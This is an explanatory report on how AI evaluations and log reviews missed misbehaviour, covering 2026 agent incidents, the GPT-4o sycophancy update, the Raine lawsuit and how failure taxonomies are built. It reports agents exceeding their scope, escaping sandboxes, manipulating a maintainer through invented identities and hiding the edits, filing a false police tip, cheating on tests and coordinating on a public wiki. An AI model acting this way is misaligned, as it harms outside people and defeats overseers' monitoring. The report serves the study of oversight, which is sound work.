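AISI responded much faster. On the morning of July 28, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The staff running the evaluation started reading the agent's transcript within minutes and found that the agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

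According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the evaluation consisted of 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. The assigned goal was narrow. In one prompt, quoted in *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it was to compromise three networks and "retrieve the final flag from the system". AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

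Over the following days, staff went through all 122 transcripts and catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, all between July 25 and July 28. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and the other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, so about a fifth of the 43 Mythos 5 runs contained at least one. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, so they were not independent.

That agent researched the open-source project's maintainers. It then invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept its code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and some later runs found and used the accounts it had left behind.

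An alert from general network monitoring showed staff that something was wrong, but only because one agent had used Tor. An agent that had contacted GitHub in the ordinary way might well not have triggered it. By reading the transcripts, staff learned what the agent had done and found similar actions in other runs, including those of a second company's model.

AISI had no monitoring built to watch this evaluation as it ran, so the failure was partly that an existing category was not applied. AISI also lacked a category for agents trying to manipulate real people, which it had not anticipated. It had expected them to use the internet for downloads, and it had not told them to avoid manipulating people.

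Task design contributed again, because in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise without exceeding its scope. AISI does not consider this a full explanation, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed several further incidents. In the best known, which did not involve hacking, Claude Haiku 4.5 had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18, it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

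According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. Whoever wrote the list was evidently thinking of damage to websites and accounts. An invented witness statement fits none of the items unless a reader takes "destructive" very broadly, so the problem was mainly that the list had no category for it.

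The false police report would also have been easy to overlook in a transcript. The model opened a page, filled in a form and submitted it, as it usually would in a successful web task. A reviewer would have had to notice that the form belonged to the police and that the sighting was invented. A search for break-ins or stolen passwords would have missed it.

Anthropic found Claude's false tip to the police in its test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That was 72 days after Claude submitted it. The police learned of the tip on October 7, when Anthropic told them. They then found it in their own records, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. The police department called the delay "unacceptable".

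Of the 2026 cases, this one fits the original claim best, because Anthropic found the behavior in its own logs when nobody outside the company had noticed it. But Anthropic had been re-examining old runs since July in response to the earlier incidents, and it is unclear whether the company would have found the tip without them.

Anthropic's October report also covers models that exploited flaws on outside servers, worked around restrictions to get paid data, and submitted forms on a government website that they should have left unsubmitted. The company describes most of this as persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. Anthropic shut off live internet access for its internal evaluations while it tested better monitoring.

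### How much the alerts and outsiders matter

The counter-evidence is substantial. Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own systems. A security alert led OpenAI to its agents, and a network alert exposed the activity at AISI. Anthropic started its July review because of OpenAI's disclosure and found the January incident while preparing files for an outside investigator. On August 4, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that two external testing partners had identified incidents involving its models.

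In another case, outsiders did nearly all of the investigating. On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a study of DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had posted roughly 17,000 messages there over six weeks, under 3,700 names. The agents shared test answers and discussed ways out of their sandbox, probably during internal tests of their hacking ability. The researchers used the wiki's edit history to rebuild deleted pages. On September 5, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

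The wiki's history, Hugging Face's server records and the police department's file of tips were also logs, though not OpenAI's. Reviewers of an agent's conduct should therefore ask which other organizations hold records of it, particularly if the agent could reach the internet.

OpenAI's own staff caught one set of failures early, while monitoring limited internal use of a model designed to work for very long periods. The company's evaluations had not captured this behavior. In one test, the model had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a real improvement, which is what the benchmark measures. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, but it spent an hour getting around its sandbox and posted them on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already copied the idea.

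OpenAI paused access to the model, added safeguards and later restored limited use. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports no serious circumvention since then. The company published this on July 20, the same day it linked other agents to the Hugging Face breach. The statement covered one closely monitored deployment and may well have been accurate, but a clean record in one set of logs is little evidence about another.

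Whether reviewers would have found these failures through ordinary reading of transcripts, without any prompt, depends largely on how common the failures were. If OpenAI launched between 20,000 and 100,000 agents, the 1,200 that used the July message board made up between 1.2% and 6% of them, and a random sample of 100 transcripts would have had at least a 70% chance of including one. At AISI, ten of the 122 transcripts came from affected runs, so a random sample of ten would have had about a 59% chance of including at least one.

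Anthropic's July search found six affected runs among 141,006. A random sample of 100 would have had a 0.4% chance of including any of them, and a reviewer would have had to read about 16,000 transcripts for an even chance of seeing one. These figures assume that the reader notices the problem, which is optimistic for runs that lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Reading a sample could plausibly have exposed the behavior at OpenAI and AISI, but at Anthropic somebody had to search for a specific sign of trouble.

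### Whether the failures were new

In its September assessment, Anthropic raises a different objection, that its four incidents were more severe than anything it had reported before but were not "categorically new failure modes". It had already described biased reasoning in Claude Fable 5, which found reasons to fix prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. It had also described recklessness in Claude Mythos Preview, which searched a computer's running processes for users' credentials. If Anthropic is right, the incidents are poor evidence that evaluation categories miss unknown kinds of behavior.

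AISI took a different view of its own incident, which mostly involved the same model, Mythos 5. It described the behavior as new and said it had never before seen an agent try to manipulate real people during a test. Anthropic's assessment does not cover the AISI runs, so the two organizations do not directly contradict each other. Anthropic also has an interest in presenting the failures as familiar, and AISI, as a government tester, has some interest in having found something new.

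Much of the disagreement comes from how broad the categories are. Recklessness, defined as a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a task, could cover the PyPI package, the invented identities and most of the attack on Hugging Face. Almost nothing is new under a category that broad. But having a name for the behavior did not help much without a test for this situation, and Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

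The objection weakens the case against evaluation categories. Anthropic's problem in the four break-ins was mainly that it didn't look at the logs, which a company can fix without discovering any new kind of behavior. OpenAI's incident has a better claim to being new, because OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorization. But the individual steps were familiar to security staff, and only the cooperation among hundreds of separate runs was unfamiliar.

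### How typical the cases are

The 2026 incidents became public because they were alarming, so they may not represent what usually goes unscored. For a wider comparison, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against a user's intention. METR rates each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both, and five included deception that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection.

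METR took 24 of the 44 cases from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Another 18 came from METR's own evaluations of models' abilities, and companies shared two anonymously. Thirteen of the 44 concern one model, Claude Mythos Preview. Because METR did not choose the cases at random, and Anthropic may publish more about such incidents than other companies do, these counts don't show what share of all incidents Anthropic's models cause.

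METR also kept only the cases it found most interesting from its own tests. It had identified more than 100 solutions that involved cheating, and it assumes there were also failed attempts. The list of 44 therefore considerably understates how common minor misconduct is. METR excluded tests designed to provoke bad behavior, which makes the collection more relevant to ordinary work. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the work or appear to have finished it.

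That pattern matches the unsolvable exercises at OpenAI and the faulty prompts at AISI. It doesn't obviously match the police tip, since filling in a form is easy. A review focused on hard tasks would be sensible, but it would probably have missed the tip.

METR believes that routine monitoring could catch all 44 incidents, because no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. This fairly strongly supports the view that most known failures go unnoticed because nobody applies a suitable check. But it cannot show that monitoring would catch every incident, because METR could not have listed one that an agent had successfully hidden. METR also cautions that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe cases.

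The collection doesn't show how long recognition usually takes. The documented delays range from days to months and are hard to compare. For OpenAI's message board, the table gives both when the board was first seen and when OpenAI understood the consequences, because giving only one date would make the company's response look much better or much worse. Anthropic's January case appears separately because staff found it in a different way.

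| Case | Assigned task or score | First in the logs (2026) | Who noticed first, and when | Time to recognition | Why it went uncounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | Capturing a flag | January | Anthropic staff gathering transcripts for METR, August | About 7 months | Unapplied category |
| Anthropic: three further break-ins | Capturing a flag | April (earliest) | Anthropic, in a search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, July 24 | Up to about 3 months | Unapplied category; at first also a misleading label |
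| OpenAI: message board and Hugging Face attack | Training tasks, then capturing a flag | May 12 | An internal team, around May 26; OpenAI made the link to Hugging Face on July 20 | 2 weeks to a sighting, 69 days to the link | Missing category, misleading label and unapplied category |
| Anthropic: false police tip | Invented tasks on random web pages | July 18 | Anthropic, in its test logs, September 28 | 72 days | Missing category |
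| AISI: 19 unsanctioned actions | Solving a hacking exercise | July 25 | AISI's security team, through a network alert, July 28 | 3 days | Missing and unapplied categories |
| OpenAI: results posted on GitHub | Training a small model in few steps | Undated | OpenAI, during monitored internal use | Short, but undated | Missing category |
| OpenAI: posts on DSEwiki | Probably hacking tests | Undated, over six weeks | Outside researchers gave the first public account, September 4 | Unknown | Unclear |

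## Chatbot failures first noticed outside the scored tests

A misbehaving agent may crash a server or trip a network alert, but chatbot conversations rarely produce such signs, because any harm happens to the user and the log contains only friendly text. In several documented cases, test scores looked normal, and developers learned of the problem from users' complaints or from staff who disliked how a model wrote.

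### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company watched early use for two days and recognized the problem by Sunday, April 27. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

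The update had gone through four kinds of checks. Automated tests on fixed sets of prompts, including tests of behavior, generally produced good results. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave a small group of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of other users. The group seemed to like it. Internal experts also talked to the model in what the company informally calls a "vibe check". Some said its behavior felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly raised flattery.

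OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, even though its published rules for model behavior, the Model Spec, discourage it and staff had been discussing the risk. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The failure was therefore mainly that OpenAI did not test for a problem it had already identified. The emphasis on malicious users probably contributed, since flattery harms well-meaning users who have asked for nothing forbidden.

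The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added the same kind of rating as a reward in training. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, this training makes the model more agreeable, and the change then looks like an improvement in the A/B test. OpenAI accepts that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and that its A/B tests lacked the right signals. Reviewers can look for this problem by checking whether any measure used in a launch decision was also a reward in training.

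OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because a few expert testers had a vague objection. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call", though that is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI does not report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, so it is hard to know how much weight such doubts deserve. Still, it would have taken little effort to delay the launch briefly and read some of the A/B conversations with the testers' complaint in mind.

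After the rollback, OpenAI started adding flattery tests to its launch process. It also committed to treating problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It planned an early-testing phase for volunteers. It had expected this update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance, so it promised to announce small updates too.

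### Goblins and gremlins

Users and staff also noticed a second, much less serious problem before any test detected it. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking the model for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" 52%.

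The numbers did not seem alarming at the time. A few months later, with GPT-5.4, users and staff noticed a bigger increase, and a second analysis led to the cause. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality that produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI traced this to a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward tended to be higher for answers containing creature words than for other answers to the same problem. The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy setting, possibly because OpenAI had trained the model on some of its own writing. The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. But GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, and employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested it in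 Codex, the company's coding tool.

Anyone with access to the logs could have counted mentions of goblins with a keyword search, but nobody had a reason to search for that word until someone noticed it. OpenAI could tell little about the cause from the overall count until it split the count by personality setting, a sensible early step with any odd habit.

### Why message scores miss harm in a conversation

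A reader can see flattery or a goblin in a single message, but some harms are visible only across a series of messages. Suppose a man falls out with his sister and talks to a chatbot about it every evening for a month. On the first evening, the chatbot suggests that he wait a day before answering her. In the second week, it tells him his anger makes sense and helps him write a message asking for space. In the third, it agrees that the friends who take her side aren't really listening to him. By the fourth week, he has stopped answering those friends, and the chatbot tells him he can talk to it whenever he likes.

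A judge model that rates each reply separately could reasonably rate every one harmless, giving the month a perfect score. A more accurate judge would not help, because those ratings are correct. The judge needs to see the earlier messages and assess something else, such as whether the man is relying more on the chatbot and less on other people. If he started a new chat each evening, even a judge that read entire transcripts would get thirty short ones with little wrong in any of them.

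Flagging every conversation that contains at least one flagged message works badly for long conversations. If a scanner wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, a harmless conversation of 300 messages has about a 95% chance of getting at least one false flag. It is more useful to check whether flags are becoming more frequent.

Long conversations can also weaken a chatbot's safeguards. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that goes against its safeguards. A test with one question and one answer measures only the first response.

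### The flagged messages in Raine v. OpenAI

OpenAI published that acknowledgment on August 26, 2025, the day the family of Adam Raine sued the company. Raine was 16 when he died by suicide that April, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In the *First Amended Complaint*, the family alleges that OpenAI's moderation software gave every message and image a probability score for self-harm. It allegedly flagged 377 messages, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The weekly number of flags rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 by April 2025.

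The family also alleges that OpenAI had the technology to analyze whole conversations and stop them, but its systems never stopped any of Raine's. An image from his last day allegedly scored 0% for self-harm risk, although months of earlier messages made its meaning clear.

If the figures are right, an alarm set at 90% confidence would have missed 354 of the 377 flagged messages. The week-to-week increase was much clearer evidence of danger than most of the individual scores, but seeing it required adding up the flags by user and by week.

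OpenAI disputes the family's account of Raine's death. The company argued in its court filing that the full chats show ChatGPT did not cause the death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It added that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) also objects that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that need more context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal.

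Both sides' counts could be accurate. A test that scores each message separately would probably count each of those hundred referrals as a success, even if the conversation around them was getting worse. Someone has to read the transcripts in order to determine how ChatGPT behaved over the whole period, because the totals of 377 flags and 100 referrals don't show that.

In a related argument, the family infers from the GPT-5 system card that OpenAI originally tested GPT-4o with single prompts, on which the model scored 100% for handling requests for self-harm instructions. The model scored 73.5% on a later test with several turns of conversation. The drop fits OpenAI's statement about long conversations, but the later test may also have used harder examples, so conversation length may not explain all of it.

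A real objection to tracking risk across conversations is that the company would build up a record of a person's mental health. OpenAI cited privacy in August 2025 when explaining why it did not refer self-harm cases to the police. But a chatbot can use earlier context without anyone informing the police. In 2026, OpenAI described "safety summaries", notes that carry safety-relevant context from one conversation into later ones. In its tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. The summaries scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some evidently contained mistakes, and a single mistake could affect many later replies.

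### New baseline tests in October 2025

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies, such as psychosis and mania, to its baseline safety tests for future models. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how common signs of these problems are and compares the August and October versions of GPT-5 on difficult test conversations.

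| Possible sign | Users in a given week | Messages | Acceptable responses, August version | Acceptable responses, October version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% | 97% |

The share of users showing signs of psychosis or mania is seven times the share of messages that show them, because these users also send many ordinary messages. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even 0.15% of users is 750,000 people.

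Such rare signs are hard to count. If 100 of a million messages (0.01%) show signs of psychosis or mania, a scanner that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will also produce about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 8% of its flags will be correct. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off between precision and recall and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

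The August version did much worse on the two new categories than on suicide and self-harm, for which OpenAI already had baseline tests. This gap is consistent with developers mostly fixing what they measure, but does not establish it, because the three sets of test conversations may differ in difficulty.

The gains by October look larger on the automated tests than in the clinicians' assessments. On the automated mental health test, the rate of unacceptable responses fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of almost 90%. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesired responses in challenging mental health conversations. The two comparisons used different older models, so the numbers need not match. But OpenAI trained the model and tracked its performance with the same written definitions of good behavior, which could well have inflated the automated result. The clinicians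 agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of responses.

OpenAI also built a set of long, difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and estimates that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in longer conversations. This work directly addresses the weakness it had described in August.

### Claude Opus 4 in conversation with itself

Long conversations can also drift in ways that nobody has classified as good or bad. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic let two copies of the model talk to each other without a task. Anthropic reports in the model's system card that 90% to 100% of these conversations quickly turned to consciousness and the models' own existence. By 30 turns, most had moved on to themes like cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or nearly empty messages. Across 200 conversations, "consciousness" appeared an average of about 96 times per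 transcript, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

Anthropic had not trained the model to do this and did not expect it. When the copies could end the conversation at any time, they usually did so after about seven turns, before the spiritual part began. Someone who read only those transcripts would have seen two models politely discussing philosophy and thanking each other.

The same drift also appeared in Anthropic's automated alignment checks, which gave the model specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful. About 13% of these interactions turned spiritual within 50 turns. In one published example, an auditor tried to draw out dangerous behavior. The model first listed the parts of a hidden network, including darknet nodes and a method for disguising cryptocurrency payments, and ended with a few lines of Zen-like verse.

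The pattern itself is hard to call a failure, and it seems to be rare in ordinary use. Anthropic used a privacy-preserving tool to screen 250,000 real conversations for signs that the model was expressing extreme happiness, and flagged 1,787. Roughly 70 of those (3.87%) were in a cluster about exploring consciousness, which is 0.03% of all the conversations screened. The screen was for expressions of emotion, so it may have missed calmer spiritual talk.

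The pattern most clearly harmed Anthropic's own tests, since a run that turns into poetry is poor evidence about the risk it was meant to measure. When Anthropic later assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5, it checked real conversations for spiritual behavior, according to Meditations on Digital Minds' *Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5*.

### Replaying real conversations before a launch

Most of these discoveries were made by chance. OpenAI has been developing a more systematic method, which *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. It builds on a December 2025 post by some of the same researchers.

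The team takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and cuts each one off after a message from the user. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehavior, and the team adds any important ones to its list. A judge model estimates how often each listed behavior occurs. After the launch, the team repeats the measurement on real traffic to check the estimates.

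Real conversations cover situations that test writers would not think of. Models also rarely recognize the replays as tests. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labeled about 5% of both real and replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% for each group of conventional tests.

The best evidence that replays can expose unlisted behavior comes from calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues conclude that their audit would have found this before release. However, they ran that check after release, and the behavior was fairly common, so they describe the result as limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity.

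The audit was also limited to new forms of misalignment. Models in the same series were mentioning goblins more and more often over the same months, yet the team reports calculator hacking as the only significant new misalignment it knows of in that traffic. Both accounts can be true, because mentioning goblins often is hardly misalignment. Anyone told that an open-ended audit found nothing therefore needs to know what kinds of behavior would have counted as a finding.

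It is unclear whether replaying real conversations would have stopped the GPT-4o update. The A/B test in April 2025 already involved real conversations with users, but OpenAI had no measure of flattery. A replay would have helped only if the audit had treated pleasant, agreeable answers as a problem.

The team tested its forecasts on GPT-5.4 in 20 categories, including emotional reliance and mental health. It predicted 10.6 cases of emotional reliance per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 32.1. The previous model's rate was 12.6, so assuming no change would have been slightly more accurate. The worst error was for calculator hacking, with a forecast of 1.7 and an actual rate of 35.2. The method beat the assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

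The forecast for emotional reliance may be low partly because only single messages are scored. The new model writes one reply at the end of a conversation that an older model conducted, and the judge labels only that reply, so a model that gradually encourages dependence over many turns has no chance to do so. Williams and colleagues attribute their largest errors mostly to differences between the replay software and the real product, and they report that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments. That result is evidence against the single-reply explanation, though the explanation would be worth testing separately on emotional reliance.

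OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts its method's detection limit at about one case in 200,000 messages and recommends targeted tests for rarer harms. The sample also leaves out temporary chats, conversations with file attachments and users who do not allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People may well use temporary chats or opt out of data sharing for the sensitive conversations that matter most here.

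Reviewers outside the company can run a less accurate version of the exercise using public data. The team repeated it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

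## How evaluation categories are drawn

OpenAI's researchers had to choose the 20 kinds of behavior they would count before they could forecast anything from replayed conversations. The designers of every evaluation make this kind of choice, and it largely determines which behaviors stay unscored. They decide whether to start from feared harms or from transcripts, how much of a log one label covers, whether a case can have several labels, whether to grade severity, and how broad each definition should be. Researchers often call the finished list of categories a taxonomy.

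### Starting from feared harms

AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots, starts from harms that people want to prevent. It comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium that grew out of a project to measure computing speed. As Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, explain, a working group agreed on 12 hazard categories:

- physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons
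- nonphysical hazards: intellectual property, defamation, nonviolent crimes, hate and privacy
- contextual hazards, which matter only in some products: sexual content and specialized advice

A written rule for each category separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. For example, a chatbot may describe a violent crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse one.

Three suppliers then wrote most of the prompts meant to draw out bad answers. The English set has 24,000 prompts, half for practice and half for the official test, with 1,000 per category in each half. A group of judge models labels each answer as violating or not, and the score is the percentage that violate. The grade depends mostly on how this score compares with that of a reference system based on two of the safest small open models. If 2% of the reference system's answers violate and 0.8% of a chatbot's do, the ratio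 is 0.4 and the chatbot earns "Very Good", which requires a ratio of 0.5 or less. "Excellent" requires that at most 0.1% of answers violate, or 12 out of 12,000.

The benchmark has kept the same 12 categories as it has grown. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* describes versions in English, French and Chinese, a separate test of prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and results for 109 models. A separate project covers agents.

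Starting from feared harms makes sense when waiting for an example would be reckless, as with help in building a nerve-gas weapon. It also lets outsiders argue about the rules before anyone applies them. But the categories can cover only harms that someone thought of, and a rule that is easy to apply may not catch the harm it was written to prevent. In the specialized advice category, raters check whether medical or legal advice comes with a disclaimer, but not whether it is accurate. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose and adds "ask your doctor" would pass.

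### Starting from transcripts

Cemri and colleagues took the opposite approach in 2025 when they built MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, for systems in which several agents divide up a task. Six expert annotators examined seven such systems on more than 200 tasks and identified 14 failure modes in three groups: faults in how the system or task is specified, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of results.

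MAST covers agents on the same team. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor for agents that work for different people or organizations, such as a buyer and a seller. The researchers gave each agent its own private files and instructions, and recorded more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios, ranging from legal work to contract negotiations.

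Software first tagged simple events, such as whether one agent had contacted another. The researchers then read transcripts, noted what they saw, and merged and revised their notes until the categories stopped changing. Finally, they compared the most important labels with records of what happened on each agent's computer. They ended up with 20 failure modes in four groups: finding and delegating to other agents, keeping records consistent, verifying claims, and conduct.

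The last step matters because agents' statements are unreliable. In one antitrust task, an agent said it had not reviewed an expert's report because nobody had provided it. Another agent had the report, and the first had never asked for it. Someone reading only the finished document would have had no reason to doubt the statement.

The researchers also found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. A committee listing harms in advance would probably not have thought to look for this, since nothing visibly goes wrong when an agent skips a check. Finding gaps like this is the main advantage of starting from transcripts.

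The disadvantage is that the list can include only what happened in the runs someone read. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which sorts 3,211 failed runs under 26 detailed labels, gives a rough idea of how many runs reviewers need to read. Random samples of 50 runs contained about 81% of those labels on average, samples of 500 contained 95%, and samples of 2,000 contained 99%. All the broader categories appeared within 50 runs. Flattery between agents was among the rarest labels. These percentages somewhat overstate how much small samples capture, because they leave out behaviors that the researchers never labeled or that happened only in successful runs.

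A label on a failure list may not indicate failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's failure modes to agents carrying out investigations. One of them, repeating a step, appeared in 71% of Gemini 3 Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. Some repetition is probably part of working through a problem, as with the failed tool calls on SciCode.

### What agreement between raters measures

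The usual evidence that categories are sound is that different people apply them in the same way. But two raters will agree on some cases by luck, particularly if there are only two labels. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

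Suppose two raters label 100 runs. Both say "failure" on 40 and "success" on 50. They disagree on the other ten, with each rater calling five of them failures. They agree on 90 runs, so pₒ is 0.90. Each rater used "failure" 45 times and "success" 55 times, so by chance they would both say "failure" on 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25% of runs and "success" on 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25%. Adding these gives a pₑ of 0.505, so kappa is 0.395 / 0.495, or about 0.80. On a common scale for kappa, that value is on the border between "substantial" and "almost perfect" agreement.

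Kappa depends heavily on how common the behavior is. If the raters had agreed on only two failures and 88 successes, and had disagreed on the other ten in the same way, they would still have agreed on 90% of runs, but kappa would have been about 0.23. Serious misbehavior is usually rare, so a reviewer should ask for the underlying counts as well as the kappa.

Kappa also doesn't measure whether the list of categories is complete. Raters can reach a kappa of 1 with a list that lacks the most important category. If one of the 40 runs that both raters labeled "failure" had deleted a customer's database, kappa would still be 0.80, because both raters correctly chose "failure" and had no separate label for the deletion.

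For MAST, trained experts reached a kappa of 0.88 using definitions they had already refined through repeated studies of their own agreement. That is good evidence that the 14 modes are usable, but not that there are only 14. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case that fits none of them well, in which a group of agents making a forecast settled on a midpoint in order to agree. The closest MAST mode concerned agents that interpret the same target differently.

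| List | Categories | Where they came from | What one label covers | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 12 hazards in 3 groups | Harms that a working group chose | One reply to one prompt | Three people rated sampled answers; the majority decided |
| MAST | 14 failure modes in 3 groups | Seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks | One run | Cohen's kappa of 0.88 among experts |
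| Shekkizhar and colleagues | 20 failure modes in 4 groups | More than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios | One agent's part in a run | Comparison of important labels with computer records |

### Units, labels, severity and breadth

Small units are easy to label and show exactly where something happened. AILuminate labels single replies, and MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* acknowledges that this excludes hazards that develop over a longer conversation. Labeling an entire run captures more context but can make it unclear which agent was responsible. Shekkizhar and colleagues therefore assess each agent separately, since a buyer can do well in a negotiation because the seller's agent gave away a confidential price.

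Raters also need to see the parts of the log that their labels describe. In *MAESTRO* (2026), judge models received the same definitions of failure, the final response and the correct answer, but still disagreed about what caused the failures. This is unsurprising because the cause often lies much earlier in the run.

Allowing only one label per case keeps totals simple, but it can put a case in the wrong category. AILuminate assigns each violating answer to the category of its prompt. If a prompt about defamation leads a chatbot to explain how to commit fraud, the answer counts against the defamation grade. The overall grade is still correct, but a developer who relies on the category grades might fix the wrong problem. Allowing several labels per case would avoid this, though the category totals would add up to more than the number of cases. That is a minor drawback for log review, because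 real incidents often involve more than one kind of misbehavior.

Severity grades can reveal changes that a total count hides. OpenAI found that serious unauthorized messages had increased even though the total held steady. But people struggle to agree on severity. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read reports of ten incidents and rated each for ten types of harm. The pilot measured their agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes disagreements by the square of their size, so a rating of 1 against 4 counts nine times as much as 1 against 2. The reviewers scored 0.31 on severity. They agreed more, at 0.56, when assigning incidents to the risk levels in the EU's AI Act.

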